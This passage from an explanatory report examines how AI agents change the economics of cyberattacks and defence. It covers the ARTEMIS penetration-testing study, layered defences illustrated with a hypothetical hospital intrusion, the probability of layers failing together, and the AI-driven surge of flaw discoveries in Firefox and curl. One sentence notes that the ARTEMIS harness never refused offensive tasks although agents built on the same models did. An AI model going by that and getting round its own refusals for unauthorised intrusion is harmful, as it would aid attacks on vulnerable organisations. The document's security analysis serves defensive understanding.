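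An attack is profitable when the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. For example, if a dental practice would pay $20,000 to get its files back and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of success, the attack is worth $2,000 on average. It would lose money if it took $3,000 of an expert's time, but make money if an AI agent could do the work for $300.

Chauvin adds that many small targets were already worth more than an attack on them would cost. Attackers still skipped them because they had too few skilled people to attack every profitable target. A gang that can manage 50 attacks a year picks the 50 most profitable, and the dental practice might rank 400th. AI agents remove that limit too, because the gang can run many copies at once.

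Getting into a network is often the cheap part of an attack. Criminals who specialise in selling network access typically charge about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, according to Verizon. The buyer of an ordinary account still has to find a way from it to something valuable, and this step differs most from one victim to the next.

These differences used to give victims some protection, because an automated attack that worked on one setup might fail on another. Chauvin expects criminals to build AI agents into malware so that it can adapt to each system and write convincing messages to a victim's contacts. He thinks AI-run intrusions could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more, and might remain a serious problem long after defenders have run out of product flaws to fix.

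Murphy and Stone also expect more people to become attackers, since a model can guide a beginner through steps that once required training. Investigators may also find it harder to identify the culprits, because they often rely on traces of the attackers' habits, such as working hours, file names and reused tools. One objection is that many attackers hold back for fear of provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers misjudge the damage they will do. The group accused of the 2021 attack on the Colonial fuel pipeline in the United States said it had not meant to cause shortages.

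Their forecast depends on criminals having capable models that will carry out their requests. It also understates the risk small organisations already faced. Verizon's data include 7,152 breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, almost a third of the total, so many criminals already found them worth the effort.

There was still little evidence of fully automated attacks in the period these sources cover. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 malicious users whom Anthropic had acted against between March 2025 and February 2026. They mostly wanted help with well-known methods, and fewer than 1% were rated high or critical risks. Virtualization Review reports that in a campaign investigated by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, an attacker used AI to scan for seven vulnerabilities but carried out the exploitation by hand. The attacker never fully took over the intended targets,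 partly because of how some had configured their systems.

### Testing one's own network with AI

Defenders can use the same agents on their own deployments. Companies already hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and report what they find. Human testers are too expensive for most organisations to employ all year, but AI could make this testing routine.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on a live network of about 8,000 machines in the computer science department of a large research university. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each, asked them to spend at least ten hours testing the network, and gave them accounts with a student's permissions. They also ran six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a harness they built, on the same network. In ARTEMIS, one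 model supervises others and assigns their tasks, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it.

The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month, set deadlines for fixing them and enforced strict patching. Each of the ten professionals still found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system. The weaknesses included default passwords, outdated server-management software, a mail server that let anyone send genuine-looking messages, and a remote console that gave control of Windows machines without a login.

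Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding for its severity and technical difficulty. The better version of ARTEMIS, which combined several companies' models, submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. It came second with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4 and ahead of the other nine. A cheaper version that used only GPT-5 also submitted 11 findings, six of them valid, and beat half of the professionals. The existing agents did worse. Two refused the task, a third got stuck at the start, and the others mostly reported things that a simple scanner could find.

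ARTEMIS could examine many machines at once, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never returned to it. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. They gave up because modern web browsers would not load the server's outdated control page, but ARTEMIS worked from the command line instead. Old, neglected machines like this are a typical problem in deployments.

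The lack of a browser also caused ARTEMIS to miss an unprotected remote console that eight of the ten professionals found. The console was easy to use with a mouse and a screen, but ARTEMIS reported only minor faults in the same system and moved on. It also reported logging in to some systems with default passwords when the site had only sent it back to the login page. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them in at least one attempt. They concluded that its main difficulty was recognising weaknesses, and that it could usually exploit them once it was told where to look.

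The stronger AI system saved almost no money by the hour. Lin and colleagues estimated that a professional cost $60 an hour and the GPT-5 version about $18, but the stronger combination, which came second, cost $59. A full 16-hour run cost $291 with GPT-5 and $944 with the stronger combination. The comparison uses models from 2025, and scores on hacking benchmarks such as CyberGym have risen sharply since then.

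Ten hours was also short for everyone, since penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, which made the test easier than a real intrusion. An organisation testing itself would allow such actions too, so the results are a better guide to what defenders can find than to what attackers can do without being blocked. Ten people are also too few for reliable statistical comparisons.

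### Who gains more

Defenders have one advantage that the university test did not measure. The hospital can give an agent its full list of machines and accounts, every permission and the source code of its in-house programs. The agent could then find the path from the receptionist to the patient database by reading the permissions, while an intruder would have to find it step by step without raising an alarm.

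But one search is unlikely to be enough. The ten professionals found 49 valid flaws between them, and none found more than 13. Two of the flaws appeared in most reports, while most of the others appeared in only one or two. If attackers and defenders search a network as differently as these testers did, a defender who runs a single test will leave many flaws for an attacker to find.

Testing a live network also carries risks that attackers can ignore. A large scan can slow down or stop important services, so Lin and colleagues had someone watch every AI session, ready to end it, which a dental practice has nobody to do. Model refusals also restrict attackers less than they might seem to, because ARTEMIS never refused the task, even though it used the same models as two agents that did.

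Finding a flaw is often easier than getting the organisation to fix it. Years before its breach, Equifax commissioned an audit that found eight deficiencies in how it installed fixes and recommended an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company did not carry out the recommendations in time. In a small sample of suppliers' cloud systems, Verizon found that companies took almost eight months to resolve half of the reported weak passwords and excessive permissions. Staff may not know which permissions are excessive, and removing the wrong one can stop a colleague from working.

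Each repair also protects fewer organisations. When a maker fixes a product, everyone who installs the update is safer, but when the hospital removes a dangerous permission, it protects only itself. A new employee or connection can create another attack path, so every organisation has to keep searching at its own expense. Large organisations with security teams can do this, and AI testing may help them more than AI attacks hurt them. Small organisations that neither run the tests nor act on the results are likely to be worse off because of AI.

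Companies that host other organisations' systems could change that balance, because they can require a safer setting for thousands of customers at once. In a sample that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without two-factor authentication on a rented cloud infrastructure service, so a stolen password could open it. Customers of Snowflake, a data service, had recently suffered a widely reported wave of account thefts. Verizon thinks most of them learned from the thefts, but 14% still had an administrator account there without two-factor authentication.

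## The case for layered defences

A hospital can limit the damage from a software flaw without knowing that the flaw exists. If an attacker breaks into its booking website but can't reach anything valuable from there, the flaw that let them in matters much less. Defence in depth prepares an organisation for such break-ins, and the recommended precautions are much the same whether its software has ten undiscovered flaws or a thousand.

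### Where the idea comes from

The main definition in *defense-in-depth*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to put barriers across many layers of an organisation. Another definition in the entry, from a standard for industrial control systems, adds that the barriers should differ in kind, so that one technology catches attacks that another misses. In *Mitigating malware and ransomware attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to assume that some malicious software will get in. Several safeguards at each layer give them more chances to notice and stop it.

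The phrase "defense in depth" comes from the First World War. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in the NRC's *Defense in Depth* that the French and German armies built deep systems of connected trenches, so that overrunning the front line was not enough to break through. Engineers at the wartime plutonium reactors in Hanford, Washington, borrowed the military language for their sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. Their "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase itself seems to have entered nuclear safety in 1958.

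Some time after September 2000, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Defense in Depth*, a short paper that applies the idea to computer networks. Unlike reactor accidents, attacks on a network come from people who deliberately search for gaps between its layers.

### What the argument assumes

The argument needs three premises, and the first is that defenders will always have missed some flaw. The NSA thought that even the best products have weaknesses, so an adversary would eventually find a usable one. More recently, *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, says organisations should assume that attackers will get in, because AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and zero-days can be hard to prevent or even detect.

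Holley of Mozilla thinks the search for bugs in Firefox can be finished, but the case for layered defences does not depend on flaws never running out. A hospital runs dozens of products with its own settings and connections, and on any given day it cannot tell whether an attacker knows of a flaw in one of them.

Safeguards must also fail in different ways. A flaw in the booking website does not unlock the cupboard where the hospital keeps its backup disks. The NSA wanted each safeguard to present a unique obstacle, and gave the example of one firewall (a filter that decides which connections may pass) at the edge of a network and another further in. The example works only if the two firewalls differ, because one flaw may open both if the hospital buys them from the same maker.

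Finally, each layer must give defenders a chance to stop or at least notice the attacker. The NSA therefore asked for both protection and detection at every layer, since the risk of discovery also makes an attack less attractive.

### One intrusion, layer by layer

Suppose the program behind the hospital's booking website has a flaw that only one criminal gang knows about. The gang wants to encrypt the patient records and demand money for their return. Most of the safeguards in this example appear in the NCSC's guidance or in NCSC NZ's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, which lists ways to keep a breach from progressing.

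The hospital first reduces its exposure. Its staff list every system that answers connections from the internet and shut off those that don't need to, such as an old file-transfer server and the control page for the backups. This would stop the attack if the gang's flaw were in one of those systems. But the flaw is in the booking site, which has to stay open for patients, so the gang gets in.

The gang now controls the booking program, which runs in a sandbox. The sandbox lets the program use only its own files and connect only to the appointments database. To reach the rest of the server, the gang needs a second flaw, in the sandbox.

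Suppose the gang has one. It searches the server for passwords and finds the booking program's. In a careless hospital, this might be an administrator's password that works everywhere. Here, the program has its own account, set up with least privilege, meaning it has only the access its job requires. It can look up free slots and add bookings but cannot open medical records. The gang can still read whatever patients type into the site from now on, and none of the later layers undoes that.

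The gang then targets the staff, sending a receptionist a message that seems to come from the IT department, with a link to a copy of the hospital's login page. Many organisations ask for a code from the user's phone as well as a password, but someone who types a password into a fake page will usually type the code too, and the gang can use both within seconds. A phishing-resistant login, such as a small security key that plugs into the computer, works only at the real site's address, so the gang gets a password it can't use without the key.

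But one former temp's account never got a key, and the gang uses it to reach a computer in the outpatient office. The hospital has segmented its network, dividing it into zones and restricting the connections between them. Office computers can reach email and the appointment system, but not the laboratory, the backup server or the X-ray machines. The X-ray machines run an operating system that no longer receives updates, and the NCSC advises organisations to separate such obsolete systems from everything else.

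When the gang tries those connections anyway, the logs show an office computer that had never contacted the laboratory trying to do so dozens of times in a minute. The monitoring software raises an alarm, but a person or an automatic rule must then disconnect the computer. If the alarm goes off on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the gang has the weekend to continue the attack.

In 2011 an intruder entered the network of the defence company Lockheed Martin with valid credentials, after attackers had broken into RSA, whose SecurID products protect logins. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) recounts that Lockheed's security staff at first took the intruder for a new colleague. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity. The login had not kept the intruder out, so the company depended on people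 noticing odd behaviour afterwards.

If the gang gets past all this and encrypts the records, the hospital still has backups on disks that it keeps disconnected from the network. It keeps them disconnected because ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files for money, searches for backups to make victims more likely to pay. The NCSC calls up-to-date backups the most effective way to recover, but warns that recovery can take several weeks and that the malware may have copied itself into the backups before anyone discovered it. Backups also don't stop a gang that has copied the records from threatening to publish them.

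### Breaking one link

The gang had to get past every one of these layers to reach its goal, so the hospital needed only one of them to hold. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, made this asymmetry the basis of a method they developed at Lockheed Martin. They divide an intrusion into seven stages, which they call a kill chain. The attackers research the target, prepare a malicious file, deliver it, use it to exploit a flaw, install a back door, communicate through the back door, and finally act on their goal. Breaking any one stage stops the attack. Installing a security update acts only on the fourth stage, where the attackers exploit a flaw.

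Their main example is a series of emails that reached Lockheed in March 2009. On 3 March, five people received a message about an aerospace conference, with an attached PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. A similar message arrived the next day. A third email, on 23 March, carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor Lockheed knew about. But the attackers had sent it through the same internet address as the second message, concealed its contents with the same method and included the same back door. Lockheed recognised these traces and blocked the attack. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a fix on 12 May, seven weeks after the email.

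This shows that a defender can stop a zero-day without knowing the flaw, at least when the attacker reuses other tools. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse them to keep costs down. An AI model that writes a new back door for every victim would weaken that argument. Lockheed was also describing its own success, and it had a specialist team that a dental practice could not afford.

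An attacker who wants lasting control of a modern device may need to chain several flaws together, one to run code, another to escape the sandbox, a third to gain higher privileges and a fourth to survive a restart. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the training company PentesterLab, suggests that defenders use AI to search a different one of these layers each week and repair anything that looks fragile, without first proving that someone could exploit it. Attackers would then struggle to keep a complete chain working from one version to the next.

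Nyffenegger also thinks that defenders have the better models, because people who develop exploits for sale work in secrecy and cannot send their targets to a commercial AI service. The Australian Signals Directorate is less confident that attackers in general lag behind. According to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*, the agency notes that researchers have reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open models, and it no longer considers it safe to assume that hostile actors are many months behind.

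The chain argument describes a single route, but attackers can usually choose between several. In the earlier hospital example, an attacker used a receptionist's password to reach the help desk and then the patient database. Removing the receptionists' power to reset passwords would block that route, but the attacker might find another way to the help desk. Defenders therefore need at least one defence on each route that stops the attacker. The layers closest to the target, such as a strong login on the database itself or a disconnected backup, help most because many routes run through them.

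### How layers add up

Suppose, as an illustration, that an attack must pass three layers, each of which stops 90% of the attacks that reach it. If the layers fail independently, meaning that passing one makes an attack no more likely to pass the next, 0.1% of attacks get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three layers, perhaps because the attacker has an administrator's password that works on all of them. The other 95% face the layers as before. The share that gets through is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly fifty times the earlier share. A fourth layer that accepts the same password would only reduce it to about 5.0%.

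Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one event or weakness defeats several layers at once. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says defence in depth requires each level to be effective independently. Independence is hard to achieve when the adversary is a person. Gregoire points out in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the fences and barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because they all detect or delay an intruder until a response arrives. The hospital has the same problem if one person answers all its alarms and is away.

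Attackers can also try again, and AI lets them do so with little effort. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success and no risk of detection, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. But if each failed try carries a 1% chance that the defenders notice and end the attack for good, the overall chance of success falls to about 9%, because the attacker is about ten times as likely to be caught on any try as to succeed.

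| Chance of success in up to 1,000 tries | Never caught | 1% chance of being caught per failed try | 10% chance of being caught per failed try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers fail independently (0.1% per try) | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% of attacks defeat all three (5.1% per try) | almost 100% | 84% | 35% |

Detection helps much less in the second row, because the attacker usually succeeds before anyone notices. A defender with a shared weakness would gain more by removing it than by watching more closely. The table also assumes that being caught ends the attack for good. If the gang can start again an hour later from a new address, being caught does little to stop it unless the defenders learn something from the attempt that helps them block the next one, as Lockheed did.

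*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) draws on software reliability to explain how to think about layers that are neither fully independent nor identical. If two differently written programs for the same job each fail once in a thousand requests, and their failures are independent, both should fail on the same request only once in a million. In experiments, the failures were strongly correlated, so pairs of programs were much less reliable than that, though still a lot more reliable than a single program.

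For two intrusion detectors, A and B, Littlewood and Strigini use this formula:

P(both miss an attack) = Q_A × Q_B + cov

Q_A and Q_B are the average shares of attacks that detectors A and B miss. The last term is the covariance, which is positive when A and B tend to miss the same attacks and negative when each tends to catch the attacks that the other misses. The formula assumes that the detectors don't interfere with each other on any particular attack.

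Suppose half of all attacks come by email and half through the website. Detector A misses 20% of the email attacks and none of the others, so it misses 10% overall. If detector B has the same profile, and the two detectors' misses are independent among email attacks, the pair misses 20% × 20% = 4% of email attacks, which is 2% of all attacks. Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only 1%, and the other percentage point is the covariance between their misses. Now replace B with a detector that misses 24% of website attacks but no email attacks. It misses 12% overall, more than B's 10%, but together with A it misses nothing.

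A buyer who picks the two products with the best average scores can therefore end up with the worse pair. Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing detectors separately on each kind of attack and making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others.

Some security specialists object that probabilities do not apply to attackers, who act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the defender is still uncertain about what will come next, but they acknowledge that attackers control the mix of attacks. If the gang learned that A and B are both weak on email, it would send only email, and the share the pair misses would rise from 2% to 4%. A figure such as "stops 90%" therefore describes past attacks, and it may change once attackers adapt.

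### Layers have flaws of their own

Many safeguards are themselves software, often with wide powers and exposed to the whole internet. By Google's count, 48% of the zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 were in enterprise technology, a record share, and several kinds of attacker used flaws in security and networking devices to get their first foothold. The news digest Briefly reports that 43 of the 90 exploited zero-days were in enterprise products, and 21 of those were in security and networking devices. So nearly a quarter of the zero-days were in equipment that organisations install to protect or connect their networks. The Google analyst Casey Charrier told The Record that protecting highly privileged devices at the edge of networks "remains a critical gap".

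An extra security product is worth having only if it stops more attacks than it lets in. In another invented example, 10 of every 1,000 attacks get past the hospital's existing layers, and a new security device would stop five of those 10. If a flaw in the device lets in three attacks that would otherwise have failed, eight get through and the hospital is safer, but if it lets in six, 11 get through and the hospital is less safe than before it bought the device.

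This objection is a strong argument against buying more products, but it has little force against much of what the hospital did. Closing an unused service, deleting an old account, narrowing a permission and unplugging a backup disk add no new code for anyone to attack. For devices that an organisation does need, the NCSC stresses prompt updates, especially for firewalls and the VPN equipment that staff use to connect from outside. Segmentation and least privilege also limit what an attacker gains by taking over one of these devices.

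### Cost, complexity and false confidence

Every layer also takes money and attention. Littlewood and Strigini note that an additional detector can only increase the share of attacks caught, but it brings false alarms, running costs and slower systems. Hospital staff who receive 300 alarms a day may overlook the important one. The NSA accepted that protection has to be balanced against cost and performance. Small organisations have the least to spend, and many have not adopted even cheap layers such as two-factor authentication.

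More protection can even reduce security. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) about the extra guards that officials wanted at US nuclear facilities after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. In the hospital, a common-mode error could occur if a new monitoring tool needs an administrator's account on every computer, because whoever takes over the tool controls them all. Social shirking could occur if the network team checks less carefully because it expects the monitoring team to catch mistakes. Managers who feel safe behind a firewall may overcompensate by postponing updates.

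Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) responds to an article in the journal *Risk Analysis* that Yellman thought overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman divides related failures into those in which one failure causes another and those in which one outside cause produces both. In a network, an intruder who takes over the firewall and uses it to block the alarms causes the first kind, and a stolen password that opens both the firewall and the backups causes the second. A designer can look for both kinds before adding another layer.

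Layers can also give a software maker less reason to repair its product, because it knows that customers will put a firewall in front of it. The customers then pay for the extra protection. This is a good reason to demand better products, including ones written in memory-safe languages, but not a reason for the hospital to remove its layers in the meantime. The hospital cannot rewrite its supplier's code, but it can separate the booking server from the laboratory this week. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, says in Risky Business' *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* that installing fixes faster will help organisations only so much, so they also need to expose less to the internet and design their systems better.

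### How far this conflicts with the baseline view

*What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Schneier and a colleague on Schneier on Security, predicts that defenders will "eventually, probably" gain more from AI than attackers, especially in phones, browsers and major internet services, which are easy to update. It still recommends layered defences for everything else. For fridges, thermostats and industrial controls, whose owners can rarely update them, it recommends a restrictive firewall that is itself kept up to date. For large systems with many interacting services, where it is hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is real, it recommends giving each part only the access it needs and making its actions traceable. Schneier's essay on instant software also imagines AI systems that block attacks before they reach software nobody can repair, and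 others that watch users' behaviour for signs of an intruder.

Bug hunting and layering also strengthen each other. In the example with three independent layers, suppose AI searches halve the share of attacks that each layer lets through, from 10% to 5%. The share that passes all three then falls eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.0125%. The searches would do little about the 5% of attacks that use a shared administrator's password, because no software maker can fix that.

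The two views disagree about what an organisation can stop doing once its software improves. If a baseline meant that all kinds of break-ins became rare, the hospital could reasonably cut its monitoring and spend the money on nurses. If it means only that maintained code contains few flaws, the hospital still has to deal with stolen passwords, deceived staff and its own mistakes. Dropping layers too early is also a worse error than keeping them too long, because the hospital may lose its patients' records in a night, whereas unneeded layers waste part of its budget each year.

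## Is the stock of old flaws running out?

Whether an organisation could safely drop some of its layers of defence depends partly on whether AI searches are using up the old flaws in maintained code. Nobody can count these flaws, because some have not been found. Researchers have to infer the number from the flaws people do find, and they were arguing about how to do so long before AI could search code.

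### Sparse or dense

In a 2014 essay for *The Atlantic*, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. He was asking how common flaws are, whereas Chauvin's sparse and dense sampling describe how much code people search. Fixing one flaw makes a program noticeably safer if it has only six, but makes almost no difference if it has six thousand, because an attacker can use another. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, so American and Chinese government hackers would mostly find different ones. But he thought some were much easier to find than others, so tools that remove many easy ones at once would do a lot of good.

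That August, Dan Geer, then head of information security at In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, proposed at the Black Hat security conference that the US government offer ten times any competing price for every flaw on the market, then publish what it bought. This would drain the attackers' supply only if flaws were sparse, and Geer believed they were sparse enough.

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla searched public vulnerability records for signs that the stock of flaws was shrinking. He could not rule out that people go on finding flaws in a given program at the same rate for years, which would happen if the stock were so large that fixing a few hardly changed it. Because every published fix creates an N-day, he concluded that the search for flaws may do more harm than good if the stock barely shrinks.

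A steady supply of new flaws can hide the fact that old ones are running out, so Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter separated the two in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed the OpenBSD operating system through 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the flaws people reported, 62% had been there from the start, and reports of these became significantly less frequent over the period. The stock of old flaws seemed to be shrinking, but slowly, since half of those found had survived for at least 2.6 years.

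A falling rate of reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. At least one flaw of about that age remained undiscovered for two decades after the study. It was 27 years old and was the worst flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD.

### Estimating what is left

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a stream. They can net the same stretch twice, without putting the first catch back, and estimate the total from how much the catch falls. The same method works for flaws if the second hunt is exactly as good as the first. Suppose a program starts with N flaws, and each hunt finds the same share, p, of those that remain. The two hunts then find:

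n₁ = pN

n₂ = p(N − n₁)

Dividing the second line by the first gives n₂/n₁ = 1 − p, so p = (n₁ − n₂)/n₁. Since N = n₁/p, the total is:

N = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

If the hunts find 80 flaws and then 60, the estimated total is 80²/(80 − 60) = 320. Each hunt then found 25% of the flaws present, and 180 remain. This estimate is rough even when every assumption holds, because chance alone gives it a standard error of about 140. A true total of 200 or 450 would not be surprising.

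The method fails when the tool improves between hunts. In the example, 240 flaws remain after the first hunt. A slightly better tool that finds 30% of them would find 72, and the formula would put the total at 800. A tool that finds a third of them would find 80, as many as the first hunt, and the formula would divide by zero. With any better tool, the estimate is negative. In Firefox, a search by Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes and Mythos Preview then found 271 bugs, so the formula gives a total of about minus two flaws. The second hunt reached flaws that the first could not, so the two counts are little help in estimating the total.

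Flaws also differ in how hard they are to find. Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 50% chance of being caught in any one hunt, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a 1% chance. The first hunt finds about 60 flaws and the second finds about 35 more. From those counts, the formula estimates a total of about 143, but there are 1,100. The estimate roughly reflects the number of flaws this tool finds easily. A better tool might also find the 1,000 hard ones easily.

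Another method compares what two different tools find in the same code over the same period. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports figures for V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In six months, Google's AI system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities there and its fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with 25% in common. If that means 25% of all the different flaws found, about 16 were on both lists, so Fuzzilli found about 36% of BigSleep's flaws. If Fuzzilli is equally good at finding the flaws that BigSleep missed, its 37 are about 36% of the total, which would be about 100. The two tools together found about 66 of those.

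Groß warns that this kind of comparison tends to understate the overlap between the tools. One likely reason is that once Google fixes a flaw that one tool reported, the other can no longer find it. Dedicated experiments on flaws reported since 2023 put the overlap at about 60%. If it had been that high in these six months, the total would be only about 54 flaws, and the tools would have found 51 of them.

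The same two lists are therefore consistent with one-third of the flaws being undiscovered and with almost all of them having been found. Both estimates leave out flaws that neither tool can find. But if a fuzzer and a language model are good at finding different kinds of flaws, their lists will overlap little even when few flaws remain, which makes the stock look larger than it is.

### Firefox since April

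Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox each month in 2025. The monthly number was 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April total consisted of 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found for the Firefox 150 release, 41 that outsiders reported, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos Preview, a third from other AI models, and a third from fuzzing and other techniques. Without Mozilla's own AI searches, April would still have had almost 80 fixes, about three times the monthly number in 2025. Some of the outsiders probably used AI too.

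Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. It wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's old bugs but was pleased with the direction.

The trend since then is hard to follow because Mozilla has changed how it counts bugs. In Firefox 150, three CVE numbers covered 316 bugs that Mozilla found itself. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its staff find. The number of Firefox CVEs could therefore rise sharply this year even if the number of bugs stayed the same. Since September, Mozilla has also released new versions about every two weeks instead of every four, so each release covers less time.

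The newsletter gives no monthly totals, but says that many recent releases have included more security fixes. Counts for individual releases fit that description. *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (Antipov, 2026) reported 76 vulnerabilities on 30 September. At the end of October, Firefox 159 contained 167 security fixes, which TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits to OpenAI's tools. About a week later, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model had identified 81 previously undisclosed Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some of the 81 may be among the 167.

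If every two-week release had 76 fixes, Firefox would get about 160 a month. That is well under half of April's number, but more than five times what was normal in 2025.

Outside researchers also kept finding serious flaws after Mozilla's big search. Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 153, on 21 July, credits Yaqoub Aldurayhim with finding a way out of the browser's sandbox. The August advisory credits Aldurayhim again, and credits Amy Burnett of OpenAI with finding two memory flaws. The 1 September advisory credits Aldurayhim with two more sandbox escapes. Mozilla rated the impact of all these flaws as high.

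Firefox is therefore not close to running out of flaws that today's tools can find. The numbers cannot show how fast it is approaching that point, because the models, the number of people searching and the code have all changed since April.

Stronger models also keep finding severe flaws in other heavily searched software. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased model developed over a few months. One let an attacker run code in Chrome after a single click by the victim, and another let an attacker run code in Linux without any click. The other three were a one-click attack on Apple's Safari browser, a way past the Android lock screen, and a way to crash or block Windows machines remotely. BigSleep and Fuzzilli were already searching part of Chrome.

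### curl since May

The record for curl, the data-transfer tool, is easier to follow because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes detailed figures. In May 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one vulnerability in curl. The next three releases fixed 49 vulnerabilities, including that one, so the single finding did not mean that curl was nearly free of flaws.

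| curl release | Date in 2026 | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | 29 April | 49 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 8.21.0 | 24 June | 56 | 18 | 9.6 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 70 | 9 | 3.9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 42 | 22 | 15.7 |

According to AISLE (2026), a firm that searches for flaws with AI, Stenberg's announcement prompted a wave of research that led to the 18 fixes in June, a record for a curl release. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) credits AISLE's tools with finding 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or person has found.

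The dip in September is misleading. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest, and some of the reports that would have come then probably arrived later. The project also brought the October release forward by a few weeks because of one serious flaw (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Together, the last two releases fixed 31 vulnerabilities in 112 days, or 8.3 per 30 days, slightly below the June rate of 9.6.

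There was no clear fall after that. By 24 October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, counted 13 more confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. In April he had expected close to 50 for the whole year, but by mid-November he had confirmed 81. The week to 21 November was quieter, with eight reports and no confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*.

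Part of that quiet comes from curl's maintainers raising the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, because AI models keep combining options in ways that no real user is likely to try. The higher bar also affected the 45 reports from OSS Scanner. Under the standards of early 2026, curl might have counted some of the 36 "just bugs" as vulnerabilities. Stenberg rated the five reports accepted as vulnerabilities low, and Anthropic's own analysis had rated 44 of the 45 low and one medium, so the two sides largely agreed that the problems were minor.

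### The age of newly found flaws

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, written in April, Stenberg proposed a better test than counting. If tools can find almost everything, the only flaws left should be recently added ones, so the age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. The project should also have fewer bugs to fix. The average and median ages of curl's vulnerabilities had not yet started to fall, and nor had its rate of bug fixes. Stenberg concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but conceded that a single project is weak evidence.

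Later figures from curl don't change that conclusion. The June release fixed the oldest flaw ever reported in curl. The project fixed 5.8 bugs a day before the April release and 4.3 a day before the September release, a period that included the month of rest. But in a little more than three weeks in the autumn, it fixed over 200, or about nine a day.

The test does react slowly, because Stenberg's curves cover every vulnerability ever found in curl. If the project had 188 known vulnerabilities with an average age of seven years when found, finding ten brand-new ones would only lower the average to about 6.6. The median age of the flaws in each release would change much sooner.

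The age of newly found flaws may also rise before it falls. A new kind of tool that reads code nobody has examined carefully for years should turn up old flaws, like the PHP one from 2009. Finding an old flaw therefore proves that earlier searches of old code were incomplete, but not how many flaws remain.

### The Linux kernel

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and decides what each program may do. Yan Shoshitaishvili, an associate professor at Arizona State University, and a group of undergraduates used that number as a benchmark. WeLiveSecurity summarises their keynote at Black Hat that summer.

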